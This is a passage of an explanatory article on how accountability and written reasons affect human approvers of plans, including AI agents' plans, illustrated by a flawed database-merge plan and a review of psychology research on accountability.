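# Accountability and written reasons as safeguards against shallow approval

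## What it means to answer for an approval

In many organisations, one person proposes a consequential action and another, the *approver*, decides whether it goes ahead. For example, a manager signs off a purchase, or a senior engineer accepts a change to a live system. A *plan* is the sequence of steps that a person or an AI agent (software that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks) submits for approval before carrying them out.

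*Shallow approval* is approving a plan without having examined it. On paper, it looks like any other approval. It can come from haste, trust in the proposer, or boredom after many requests. When a machine did the planning, another cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it does not flag, instead of checking for oneself. One proposed remedy is to make approvers answer for their approvals and write down their reasons. Under a *justification requirement*, a decision does not take effect, or is recorded as unexplained, until the approver has written reasons.

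Suppose a company has an old customer database and a new one, and asks an AI agent to merge them overnight. The agent proposes six steps:

1. Back up both databases.
2. Copy the old database's records into the new one.
3. Combine the entries of customers who appear twice.
4. Delete the old database.
5. Check that the backup restores.
6. Point the billing and support software at the merged database.

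Each step is sensible, but the order is wrong. If the backup turns out at step 5 to be unreadable, the old database is already gone and any mistake from step 3 is permanent. The approver sees the plan, an accurate summary written by the agent ("Merge customer databases overnight, with full backup") and an approve button. Swapping steps 4 and 5 would fix the plan, and someone who checked which of the six steps can't be undone would probably see this within a minute.

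### Why someone other than the planner approves

Splitting the roles is a much older idea than AI, but Eric Drexler's *open agency model* puts it in a form that fits the database case. He contrasts two pictures of advanced AI. In the first, a single agent forms a plan and acts on it, and the plan stays inside the agent, perhaps unreadable and in effect secret. In the second, generative models produce competing proposals, separate critics help choose among them, and other agents carry out the chosen steps within schedules and budgets. Because the plan passes from one role to the next, it has to be in a form that others can read, compare with alternatives and reject. Drexler adds that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection".

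He expects only that imperfect methods of making AI systems do what people intend will go further, and failures will do less damage, when the roles are separate and the actions come in small increments. He also warns that the model does not specify who or what fills each role, so one very capable system could in principle occupy several. The separation therefore guarantees a point at which someone can stop a plan, but not that whoever can stop it knows anything the planner does not.

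The value of the separation depends on the *catch rate*, the share of bad plans that the approver stops. Suppose five plans in every hundred are bad. An approver with a catch rate of 80% lets one of them through. An approver who examines nothing lets through all five, the same number as with no approver, but each now has a signature. That can be worse than having no approver, because other people may see the signature and skip their own checks. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of an AI system as monitoring its operation and intervening when necessary. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

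*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on decades of automation research, describes users of AI agents who face one permission prompt after another until they stop paying attention to what they are approving, a condition known as approval fatigue. The harms it lists include the silent editing or deletion of files. It also cites a finding that experienced software developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do. Reading the plan is therefore necessary but may not be enough, although it would have been in the database case.

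### Accountability as a belief and as an arrangement

*Accountability*, for an approver, is the expectation that one may have to explain and justify a judgment to an *audience*, which may be a person or a body, with consequences. This definition closely follows the psychological literature. In *An accountability account*, a review of research on how people experience accountability at work, Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) argue that expecting to be evaluated is not enough. The person must also believe that they might have to explain themselves, that there is an audience whose opinion counts, and that reward or sanction depends on the result. The evaluation need never take place, so long as it might. Many of the researchers they review distinguish accountability from responsibility by the outside audience. An approver can feel responsible for the customers' records even if nobody is ever likely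 to ask about them.

*LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications that run on large language models, adopts Mark Bovens's account from public administration. In that account, an actor has to explain and justify conduct to a forum, which may ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. Bovens describes an arrangement between people, while Hall and colleagues describe a state of mind, and either can exist without the other. If an audit committee reads every approval at the end of the quarter but the approver has never heard of it, the arrangement exists but the approver doesn't feel accountable. If the approver wrongly believes that the head of engineering reads every entry, the approver feels accountable even though no such arrangement exists. How the approver acts when deciding on a request depends on the belief, though the belief seems unlikely to last many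 months without an arrangement behind it.

Neither definition treats accountability as a single quantity that an organisation can increase. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), writing about intelligence analysts in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, call it an omnibus term for several variables: who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences for passing or failing. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist whose experiments shaped much of this field, told Beck (2017) in an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment and only quite specialised ones do. The next section discusses which ones.

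### A name, an evaluation and a reason

A justification requirement usually identifies the approver by name, leads them to expect evaluation, and requires them to give reasons. Arguments about accountability tend to conflate these three effects. In the database case, a log of which user pressed the button supplies only a name. A quarterly count of each approver's failed merges adds evaluation but still requires no explanation. A text box headed "Why are you approving this?" requires reasons, but it can do so without a name or an evaluation if the entries are anonymous and nobody reads them.

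People can judge their own work more strictly when they must defend the judgement by name than when they can defend it anonymously. People usually overrate their own work, and *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, 2002) reports experiments in which American undergraduates wrote a short essay and graded it themselves. In the third experiment, 150 students wrote on whether the United States should explore Saturn. One group expected to defend their grades, by name, to a doctoral student who had won writing awards. A second group had to explain and defend their grades in writing to the same reader, but anonymously. The third group understood that their grades were confidential and needed no defence. On an 11-point scale, the groups gave themselves average grades of 7.21, 7.94 and 8.27 respectively. The first group was clearly stricter than the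 other two, whose averages were too close to tell apart statistically, so writing reasons anonymously had at most a small effect.

That comparison varied the medium as well as the name, because the named students expected a conversation and the anonymous ones wrote. When the experimenters asked the anonymous writers whether they would need to explain their grades, 21 of the 49 who answered said no, which suggests that the requirement had not fully registered.

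The fourth experiment, with 115 students, varied the reader. Some students learned that the reader was highly judgmental, would go through every sentence and would note down an impression of the essay. Others learned that the reader was relaxed and would form no impression. Among students who had to defend their grades by name, those facing the harsh reader gave themselves 6.37 and those facing the relaxed one 7.78. Students who had nothing to defend gave themselves 8.08 when the reader was harsh. Having to give reasons made students markedly stricter only when they expected a critical reader. Sedikides and colleagues conclude that expecting to be evaluated explains much of the effect. The grades fit that conclusion, but their own check was weak: students with the harsh reader scarcely expected evaluation more than the others did (4.39 against 4.03 on a seven-point scale, a gap well within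 chance).

The experiments are more useful to approvers as a warning than as an estimate. They measured how generously students graded themselves, not how accurately, and judging one's own essay is a different task from judging somebody else's plan. But they make it hard to assume that a box for reasons also supplies the other two ingredients.

### The five parts of a justification requirement

Two companies may both "require reasons" and have little else in common, because the rule involves at least five separate choices. The next five sections cover these choices in the order below, and later sections cover machine advice and the plans of AI agents.

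The first choice is who the approver answers to. Tetlock and Mellers point out that an audience may have equal or higher status, its views may be known in advance or not, and it may tolerate dissent or punish it. An approver who answers to a manager who wants the merge finished by Monday is in a different position from one who answers to a database specialist whose opinion they can't guess.

Under *process accountability*, the audience judges how the approver reached the decision. Under *outcome accountability*, it judges how the decision turned out. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe the pure forms as extremes, each with minimal regard for what the other measures, and say that most real systems are hybrids that weight the two differently depending on the task. The two forms can lead to opposite judgments of the same approval. Suppose backups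 are sound 49 times in 50 and an approver waves the six steps through without checking their order. An audience that counts only lost databases will find the approver competent 49 times in 50, while an audience that asks how the approver checked the order will object every time.

A third choice is what the text must contain. A rule may accept any text, including "Reviewed, looks fine." That is *boilerplate*, stock wording that would fit any case and doesn't show whether the approver examined this one. Or the rule may ask a question that only someone who has read the plan can answer, such as which step nobody can undo and what protects the company if that step goes wrong. This question takes longer to answer, but it is much harder to answer without reading as far as step 4.

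The organisation must also settle which decisions the requirement covers: every plan, only plans with an irreversible step, only approvals, only refusals, or only decisions that go against a machine's recommendation. This choice affects how much effort each answer takes. If refusing the merge takes a paragraph and approving it takes a click, a tired approver has a reason to approve that has nothing to do with the plan.

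The fifth and last choice is who, if anyone, actually reads the reasons and what happens as a result, whereas the first was about the audience the approver has in mind. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight of single outputs in real time, oversight of how a system behaves over many cases, and oversight that enforces regulations and contracts. A reader might work at any of these levels. One who sees the approver's note at six in the evening can still stop the merge. Another, reading three months of notes together, might notice that the agent keeps deleting before it tests, and have its instructions changed. A third may open the file only after a disaster, looking for someone to blame.

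One objection to requiring written reasons is that reviewers may be blamed for failures they could not prevent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that services loans and proposes to freeze customers' accounts, with a human reviewer who approves three hundred of its proposals a day. Over eight hours without a break, that leaves 96 seconds for each. According to the book, the reviewer's approval does not transfer any responsibility. Human oversight under the European Union's AI Act is a control that the organisation deploying the system has to provide, while accountability under data protection law stays with the organisation in charge of the data. The book borrows the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the reviewer, who absorbs the blame for a system's failure without the authority or information to prevent it. Requiring written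 reasons from such a reviewer would create a record that could be used to blame them, and very likely would not help them catch more errors. The requirement can only work if the reviewer has the time to read the plan, enough knowledge to see what is wrong with it, and the power to send it back.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* goes further and places the remedy in the grounds on which the planner acted, before a human has to catch the error. For the database merge, this would mean making the agent state why the deletion comes before the test, or having a program automatically reject any plan that deletes data before testing the backup. Where somebody can write such a check in advance, it is probably a better safeguard than human approval. The approver's role is to catch the bad plans that nobody foresaw well enough to write a check for.

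## How expecting to explain yourself changes a judgment

People who expect to explain a decision start preparing the explanation while they are still deciding, and this can change the decision for better or worse. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, distinguish three ways of preparing. They assume that people avoid mental effort when a shortcut will do. Whether an approver can take a shortcut depends on whether they know what the audience thinks and whether they have already committed to an answer.

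### Three responses to an audience

Approvers who know the audience's view, and have not yet taken a position, can adopt that view and have no reason to weigh the case further. Tetlock and colleagues call this mental shortcut the *acceptability heuristic*. Similarly, negotiators who must justify a deal to the people they represent find it harder to compromise, most plausibly because they know that their side favours toughness and they don't want to look weak.

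The shortcut is unavailable when the approver does not know what the audience thinks. They have to imagine several possible critics, work out what each would object to, and either find an answer or change the decision. This is *pre-emptive self-criticism*, the response people usually hope for when they require reasons. An approver of the database merge might imagine a critic asking how anyone knows that the backup works. The answer is the restore test at step 5, and an approver who looks for it has a good chance of noticing that step 4 removes the old database.

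Once an approver has said yes, changing course looks like weakness or incompetence, so the approver instead looks for reasons why the decision was right and the critics are wrong. Tetlock and colleagues call this *defensive bolstering*. They cite an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. Such a board might have been a good safeguard before the first payment.

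People can also combine these responses. Someone facing an unknown audience might guess its view, lean towards it, and still look for flaws in the resulting judgment. Not everyone with a known audience conforms. Sedikides and colleagues, summarising earlier research, write that people shift towards an audience's view when they know or can guess it, mostly on matters of little personal importance to them and mainly when the audience has power over them. An approver who answers to their own manager about somebody else's database fits that description fairly well.

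### Testing the responses on political opinions

Tetlock first compared known and unknown audiences in 1983. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, which summarises his 1985 review, some participants expected to justify their views to someone they knew to be liberal or conservative, and others to someone whose views they did not know. Participants with a known audience shifted their stated positions towards that person's views, and their thinking was no more complex than usual. Those with an unknown audience did not shift their positions, but they thought about the issues in more complex ways.

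The 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues repeated this comparison and also examined commitment. The 325 participants gave their opinions on four political issues: affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. In a quarter of the conditions, participants were promised complete confidentiality. In the rest, they expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. They were told either nothing about that person's views or that the person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

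Half the participants had five minutes to write down their thoughts on the issues before they marked their positions on rating scales. The other half marked their positions first and wrote afterwards. All of them knew from the start whether they would have to justify themselves.

Two trained coders then scored the written thoughts for *integrative complexity*, on a scale from 1 to 7. A participant who wrote only that the death penalty is barbaric scored 1. One who felt that some crimes deserve it but worried about executing the innocent scored 3. A 5 required some explanation of how the considerations affect each other, for example by supporting the penalty only where guilt is beyond doubt. Nobody scored 7. The scale measures how an argument is structured, not whether it is correct. Tetlock has used the same scoring on presidents' speeches, and he told Beck that qualifiers such as "however"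 and "although" count towards their complexity.

These are the average scores for complexity and for political position, where a higher position is more liberal, also on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, position marked first | Position, thoughts written first | Position, position marked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
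| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among the people who wrote first, those with an unknown audience had clearly more complex thoughts than the other three groups. Those with a known audience shifted their views towards that audience's, by about 0.7 of a point when it was liberal and 0.4 when it was conservative. The participants were mostly liberal, which may be why the conservative audience influenced them less.

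The gain in complexity is real but small. The most self-critical group averaged 2.05, which is below the score for stating two distinct considerations. Its typical participant only hinted at another side, which falls far short of examining the question carefully.

Accountability had the opposite effect on people who marked their positions first. Their thoughts were simpler than those of people who were not accountable to anyone, whichever audience they expected. Marking a position confidentially did not simplify people's thoughts (1.64 against 1.56, a difference within chance), so commitment had this effect only when they also expected to defend their position.

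This result may mean that people who had committed themselves stopped considering the other side, or that they had considered it earlier and then wrote down only the reasons that supported their position. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because these participants wrote nothing before choosing. Either way, the reasons an approver writes after approving are poor evidence of what they examined beforehand.

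Tetlock and colleagues had thought that conforming might be close to automatic, in which case people should have shifted towards a known audience's views whether or not they had time to think. Contrary to their model, people shifted only when they had written down their thoughts first, and the shift shrank when the researchers controlled for how many liberal and conservative thoughts each person had listed. Participants seem to have imagined how the other person saw the issue and then partly adopted that view. Conforming can therefore look and feel like thinking, and an approver who knows that the manager wants the merge done may write a paragraph of sincere and relevant reasons that all favour merging.

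### The conditions for careful thought

Accountability has a mixed record on errors of judgment. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) recount in *Accountability* that people who expected to justify their verdict in a legal case remembered more of the evidence and stopped giving extra weight to what they had read first. In another experiment, accountable people predicted more accurately how others had answered a personality test, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. But Tetlock and Mellers list experiments in which accountability made people keep spending on losing ventures, fall for plausible but false reasoning, and avoid risk and ambiguity rather indiscriminately.

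In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. They conclude that people are most likely to put effort into their thinking and criticize it themselves when they learn, before forming any opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know, that cares about both accuracy and how they reached their judgment, that is reasonably well informed, and that has a legitimate reason to ask.

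People need to know beforehand that they will have to explain their judgment, because a first impression affects how they read everything after it. In the legal case, accountability helped only if people knew about it before they saw the evidence. An approver who reads the summary ("Merge customer databases overnight, with full backup") and only then learns that they must give reasons already has a favourable impression, and is likely to read the six steps as confirming it.

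Expecting to explain a judgment can still make people more critical of work they have already finished, but it is less effective once they have judged that work. In the first of the essay-grading experiments by Sedikides and colleagues, 77 students had already written their essays when some of them learned that they would have to defend their grades to a reader whose opinion of the essay they did not know. These students graded their essays at 6.31 on a nine-point scale, against 6.82 for students whose grades were confidential. The difference is only just statistically significant. Still, the students seem to have remained open to criticising essays they were committed to, because they hadn't yet graded them.

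Approvers who don't know the audience's views can't simply copy them. The audience's interest in accuracy matters because approvers prepare for the questions they expect. An approver who expects to be asked "Why did this take until Thursday?" prepares to explain the delay, and may do so carefully without ever considering the order of the steps. Generally, an approver who expects questions about how they reached a judgment has a reason to use a method, as the next section discusses.

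An audience also has to know enough to raise a good objection. Tetlock and colleagues describe research on people who expected only to pass on their views to somebody who knew nothing about the subject. These people became more prone to the common error of blaming a person's behaviour on their character and overlooking their circumstances. People who expected to justify themselves to an audience that might know as much as they did became less prone to it. A reader who has never restored a backup may accept "full backup taken" as an answer, and the approver probably knows that.

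The last condition is that the approver accepts the audience's right to ask. An approver who sees the question as snooping, or as a ritual imposed by another department, will tend to say as little as possible. A database specialist who will have to repair a failed merge has a much stronger right to know why it went ahead than a head-office team collecting reasons for a purpose that nobody has explained.

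Few real audiences meet all these conditions, and the approver's manager often fails several. The approver knows the manager's views, and the manager may care more about the deadline than whether the plan is sound.

### When thinking harder makes things worse

Expecting to justify a judgment can make it worse, even when people don't know their audience's views. They take more information into account, which is harmful if most of it is worthless. Tetlock and Boettger studied this through the *dilution effect*, the tendency of irrelevant facts to weaken the conclusions people draw from relevant ones.

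In one experiment, 160 undergraduates predicted the grade average of a student named Robert. Some were told only how many hours he studied each week, either 31 or 3. Others were also told that his friends considered him honest, that he played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, that he described himself as cheerful, and that he had never dated one person for longer than two months. At least 80% of a separate group of students had judged each of these extra facts useless for predicting grades. Before reading anything, half the participants were told they would be interviewed on tape about how they used the information. The others were promised confidentiality.

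Tetlock and Boettger measured how far each prediction lay from the average grade of 3.0. When participants knew only the hours of study, the distance was about 0.58 of a grade point for those who did not expect to explain themselves and 0.62 for those who did. Adding the useless facts reduced these distances to 0.32 and 0.11. The useless facts thus weakened the effect of study hours on predictions by a little under half among participants who did not expect to explain themselves, and by more than four fifths among those who did.

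In a second task, the same participants judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser, and the results were similar. Useless facts moved the judgment towards the middle of the scale by 38% without accountability and by 82% with it.

Two comparisons count against the idea that accountable people simply play safe and avoid strong predictions. When participants had only the relevant facts, accountable people made predictions just as strong as everyone else's. When participants had several relevant facts pointing the same way, accountable people made stronger predictions. Accountable people used all the information they had, and whether this helped or hurt their predictions depended on how relevant the information was.

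Participants' notes show how they used the trivia to predict grades. One took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another decided that his cheerfulness meant he was superficial. A third inferred from his tennis that he had a lot of energy, and expected better grades. When the description contained trivia, accountable participants also wrote more complex notes, averaging 2.10 on the complexity scale against 1.50 for unaccountable participants. Controlling for complexity weakened the link between accountability and dilution but did not remove it, so the kind of thinking that counts as success in the political-opinion experiment was partly responsible for the error here.

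Tetlock and Boettger doubt whether this is an error. People in ordinary conversation do not usually mention irrelevant things, so a participant can reasonably assume that the researchers included the tennis for a reason. The researchers had told everyone that the information might not be useful and that they could fall back on the average, but this may not have overcome the habit. Tetlock and Boettger also suspect that the effect would vanish if the extra facts were absurd, such as storms on Jupiter.

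Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) cite an experiment in which people who were accountable for how they judged often considered more of the relevant cues but were also more likely to consider irrelevant ones.

For approvers, the danger is greatest when they have to weigh an overall impression. Suppose the agent, in its request for the merge, also mentions that the work will take nine minutes, that the new database has a cleaner layout and that the sales team is looking forward to it. An approver who tries to weigh every point may end up moderately reassured, although the order of steps 4 and 5 should settle the matter by itself. But the approver must first find that problem among the steps, and taking everything into account probably helps with that. The dilution experiment gave participants the one fact that mattered, so it provides little evidence about how well people find such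 a fact.

### What the laboratory evidence can support

These experiments are old, and most tested students in a single session. A taped conversation with another student doesn't affect anyone's career. An approver may handle thirty requests a day for years, with an audience they know well. A half-hour experiment can't show whether the effect of a new audience lasts into the second month.

Some of the samples were also small. The dilution study had ten people in each of its sixteen conditions, or twenty in the main comparisons, which combined the studious and idle versions of Robert. Psychologists have since become wary of effects from small experiments in one laboratory. The findings do have some outside support, since Tetlock and colleagues name several other groups who had seen accountability reduce errors. Opinions on capital punishment have no correct answer, so the 1989 experiment can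 show at most that people considered more sides. The personality-test predictions are better evidence in this respect because they could be right or wrong.

Studies closer to working life support the warning about known audiences more than the idea that accountability makes people think carefully. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) had account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies simulate a meeting about an advertisement. The results differed considerably from laboratory findings. Accountability did not always lead participants to emphasise the most accurate information, and it could push them towards information acceptable to the people they felt they answered to.

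In *The social context of accountability*, a Virginia Tech thesis, 191 people rated somebody's performance, some of them expecting a supervisor to review their ratings. Those who knew that the supervisor had a negative view gave harsher and less accurate ratings. The thesis also tested for the gain in complex thinking that Tetlock's work predicts, but did not find it. Two studies are limited evidence, and rating performance differs from judging a plan. But if only one of the laboratory findings holds up in workplaces, it seems more likely to be conformity to a known audience.

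The experimental literature is much larger than the handful of studies described here. Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019) conducted a systematic review, searching by fixed rules rather than choosing studies they already knew. They screened 6,559 records and kept 211 studies containing 266 experiments. These include bargaining experiments from the early 1970s, studies of hiring decisions, consumer choices and auditors' judgments about fraud, and a field experiment on police intervention in riots. The experiments that established the three responses tested only students on political opinions, but the field as a whole is broader.

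The review has limits as evidence for approvers. Its search required the words "accountability" and "experiment", so it could miss experiments in which people had to "justify" or "document" a choice, unless earlier reviews had cited them. It also covered only work published by the end of 2016, and researchers more often publish experiments that worked. The number of experiments it found, 266, doesn't show that their results would replicate.

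It seems reasonable to rely on the direction of these findings but not on their size. Several kinds of study, as well as common experience, support the claim that people lean towards a known audience and defend what they have already said. There is some evidence, but less, that an unknown audience leads people to judge better and not just write more complex sentences.

### The same merge with two different readers

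Suppose an approver's reasons for a merge decision will go to a manager who has already said the merge must happen tonight. The approver reads the six steps mostly to check that nothing in them would embarrass the manager, then writes that there is a backup, that there is a restore test, and that the work happens at night, when few customers are online. All of this is true, but the plan deletes the old database before anyone tests the backup.

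An approver may not know who will read the reasons. The reader could be the same manager, a database specialist or the head of customer support, and an approver preparing for all of them has to think of a question each would ask. The specialist would probably ask whether the backup restores, and the head of support might ask what happens if customers' records are wrong the next morning. Either question leads towards steps 4 and 5, but only if the approver knows enough to think of it.

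An unknown reader helps less if the approver has already told the manager at lunch that the plan "should be fine". The approver now has a position to defend, and an unknown critic may only make them defend it harder.

A known audience can also make people refuse more often, which is easy to mistake for better judgment. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate the difference with intelligence analysts looking for secret nuclear weapons programmes. Equally skilled analysts can set different thresholds for raising an alarm, and one who dreads missing a real case will raise many false alarms. Accountability may likewise move a person's threshold without making them better at telling real cases from false ones.

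Suppose that five out of a hundred plans are bad, and that an approver stops two of them and wrongly refuses ten of the 95 good ones. Then another team loses its data, the approver learns that the person who reads the approver's reasons now fears a repeat, and the approver starts refusing anything doubtful. Suppose also that the approver is no better than before at telling good plans from bad, and that the apparent riskiness of good and bad plans follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width, the usual textbook assumption. Stopping four of the five bad plans would then mean refusing about 42 of the good ones. The catch rate would double, from 40% to 80%, without the approver examining plans any better. Judging whether accountability has improved the approver's judgment therefore requires counting the good plans refused as well as the bad ones stopped.

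An organisation can't easily hide the reader's views from the approver. The approver in the second case will notice within weeks which reasons draw questions and which don't, and will infer from this what the reader wants. The company could pick the reader at random from several departments after the approver has written the reasons. None of the experiments described here tested this arrangement, and it would fail if every department wanted the merge done tonight.

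## Being judged on the procedure or on the result

After the database merge, a reader who holds the approver to process accountability might ask "How did you know that the backup would restore?", while one who holds them to outcome accountability might ask "Did we lose any records?" Most laboratory experiments favour process accountability, but a much longer trial favours outcome accountability. For approvers, the choice depends heavily on how often a bad approval leads to visible harm.

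### What each is meant to do

Outcome accountability leaves the method to the approver. An approver who answers only for lost data can skip a pointless form and phone the engineer who last restored a backup. According to Tetlock and Mellers, its advocates argue that rough measures of accuracy are far better than none, and that people who answer for results will look for methods that aren't in any guideline. Outcome accountability also protects dissenters, who get credit when events prove them right, even if their colleagues thought their reasoning was poor.

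Process accountability covers what the approver can control. Patil and colleagues give the example of health care, where a patient may die despite good treatment. Clinicians can learn what to change from a record of what they did, but not from a death rate. People who know that a defensible procedure will protect them should also be less anxious, and so think more flexibly.

Organisations often choose between process and outcome accountability according to whom they trust. Patil and colleagues describe a study in which managers leaned towards outcome accountability for people they suspected of cutting corners. Liberal Americans wanted it for companies' compliance with equal-opportunity law, and conservatives wanted it for public school teachers. Among participants who read that teachers had responded to outcome accountability by adjusting test scores, liberals mostly blamed the system and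 wanted to switch to process accountability, while conservatives mostly wanted stricter outcome accountability. Employees notice when the choice reflects distrust, and Tetlock and Mellers warn against letting "we will judge your results" come to mean "we do not trust you".

### How outcome accountability goes wrong

Patil and colleagues report a suggestion that pressure for results can raise stress past the level at which people think best, making their thinking rigid.

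Another is that people defend *sunk costs*, money or effort they have already spent and can't get back. Suppose the company merges its databases one region at a time, and the first region ends up with scrambled addresses. An approver judged on whether the merge succeeds has a reason to approve the second region and hope somebody repairs both, while one judged on how they decide can refuse and explain what they have learned since the first approval.

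Outcome accountability also punishes bad luck. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with a simple model from economics. An employee produces *y* = *a* + *e*, where *a* is effort and *e* is luck, and earns *w* = *s* + *by*, where *s* is a fixed salary and *b* is the bonus for each unit produced. Substituting gives *w* = *s* + *ba* + *be*, so the bonus passes on luck at the same rate as it rewards effort. Under pure process accountability, *b* is zero. The more luck there is in a job, the more an employee will prefer a fixed salary, while the employer may be tempted to push responsibility for mistakes further down the hierarchy.

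People can also manipulate results. Tetlock and Mellers recount that division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, so they produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and paying early for services, at a cost to the company. An approver could similarly take the easy plans and leave the difficult ones to a colleague, or record a lost database as the supplier's fault.

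### How process accountability goes wrong

Process accountability can become a formality. Suppose the company's procedure includes the item "Backup taken?" The approver of the merge can truthfully tick yes, because step 1 takes a backup. If the backup turns out to be unreadable and the old database is gone, the approver has still followed the procedure and so is protected from blame. Patil and colleagues call this protection political cover, and the approver has it whether the procedure is good or bad.

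Tetlock and Mellers add that people may spend their effort on convincing superiors that they are rigorous, which leaves less for the problem itself. Procedures also go out of date. A checklist written when technicians did every merge by hand may have no question about an AI agent that deletes before it tests, and an approver who is accountable only for completing the checklist has little reason to add one.

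### Why laboratory experiments favour process accountability

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of making people more responsive to evidence that a project is failing. Three worked best: making a bad outcome less threatening, setting a minimum target in advance and changing policy if the project misses it, and evaluating people on their decision process instead of their outcomes. All three may have worked because they give people a way to stop without simply admitting failure. A company could set such a target for its merge by agreeing beforehand to cancel the work if the backup has not restored by ten o'clock. However, the experiment was about abandoning a failing project, and an approver first decides whether to start one.

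Patil and colleagues also cite Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), who ran three experiments in which participants made probability judgments about other people's attitudes. Those who were accountable for their process gave better-calibrated probabilities. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. For example, about 70% of the statements someone calls 70% likely should be true. But good calibration doesn't require telling one case from another. If one plan in 200 is bad, an approver who gives every plan a 0.5% chance of being bad is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the bad ones.

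Patil and colleagues see two reasons to doubt that such results carry over to organisations. First, experimenters usually left people under process accountability unsure what the evaluators would count as a good procedure. This uncertainty pushes people to think of several objections, as an audience with unknown views does. Organisations tend to publish their procedures, so approvers can simply conform to them. Second, people under process accountability typically expected an interview about how they had made their decisions, while people under outcome accountability often expected only a bonus. Some of the benefit of process accountability may have come from feeling respected, because people believed that someone wanted to hear their views.

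The effect of process accountability also depends on the type of task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which participants judged a quantity from several *cues*, or pieces of information. In *elemental* tasks, each cue adds its own amount to the answer, as in *y* = 2*a* + 3*b*. In *configural* tasks, the effect of one cue depends on another, as in *y* = *a* × *b*. Process accountability consistently produced better judgments than outcome accountability in elemental tasks but lost this advantage in configural ones.

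De Langhe and colleagues attribute the difference to how people solve the two kinds of task. In an elemental task, people can work out how much each cue contributes and add up the contributions, and being held accountable for their process makes them better at this. In a configural task, adding up fails, and people do better by comparing each case with similar ones they remember. Being held accountable for their process didn't improve this kind of judgment. In the second and third studies, the effects also depended on participants' analytical intelligence and on how much they favoured rational thinking.

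The flaw in the merge plan is configural. Deleting the old database is safe only if someone has already restored the backup, so an approver who scores the risk of each step separately could miss the problem. Process accountability can still help with plans, because an audience can ask directly about the combination, with a question such as "What protects us if step 4 goes wrong?" De Langhe and colleagues' participants had to find the relationship between the cues themselves, whereas a good question can point an approver to the relationship between the steps.

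It is less clear how much this supports outcome accountability. Patil and colleagues describe the configural result as an advantage for outcome accountability, but de Langhe and colleagues claim only that the advantage of process accountability disappears. In *Contingencies*, a summary of de Langhe's doctoral research, the Erasmus Research Institute of Management concludes that judging decision makers on outcomes is justified because most business problems are complex and nonlinear. That goes further than the finding. If process and outcome accountability work equally well, other considerations, such as blame for bad luck, should decide between them.

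Later work is mixed. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017) casts doubt on the idea that answering for a process makes people more analytical. By contrast, Marcel van Rinsum and his co-authors tracked people's eye movements as they made project funding decisions, and found that those who answered for their process decided better on average (van Rinsum, 2020, *How to improve project funding decisions*). Those who answered for outcomes improved greatly when they had a diagram of causes and effects. This fits the complaint that outcome accountability holds people to a good result without showing them how to get one. Someone approving the merge might also benefit from a diagram showing which steps depend on which.

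### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Psychologists had usually studied accountability in a single session, on tasks whose answers the researchers already knew. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, studied it over ten months on questions about world events. Their 1,850 forecasters took part in a tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community, with up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015. Forecasters gave probabilities, could write reasons, and could update their forecasts until each question closed.

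Everyone first took a 90-minute online course on forecasting. It taught them, for instance, to look up how often similar events had happened and to review their past mistakes. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned the forecasters to one of three kinds of accountability:

- Under outcome accountability, only accuracy counted. Forecasters received a score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month.
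- Under process accountability, forecasters received a monthly score from 0 to 100 for how they worked. Half came from the amount of activity, such as how often they updated their forecasts and how many links they included in their reasons. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the written reasons were and how well they applied the course. About eleven people rated the average set of reasons.
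- Under hybrid accountability, accuracy and process counted equally.

Some forecasters worked alone and others in teams. A separate group had no accountability at all.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared errors in a forecast. If a forecaster gives 75% to the answer that comes true and 25% to the other, the score is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. Zero is perfect, a fifty-fifty forecast scores 0.5, and complete certainty in the wrong answer scores 2. The table gives the scores of each group's averaged forecasts. The last column gives the probability that a forecaster would have to put on the correct answer to a two-answer question to get that score.

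| What forecasters answered for | Average Brier score | Equivalent probability for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
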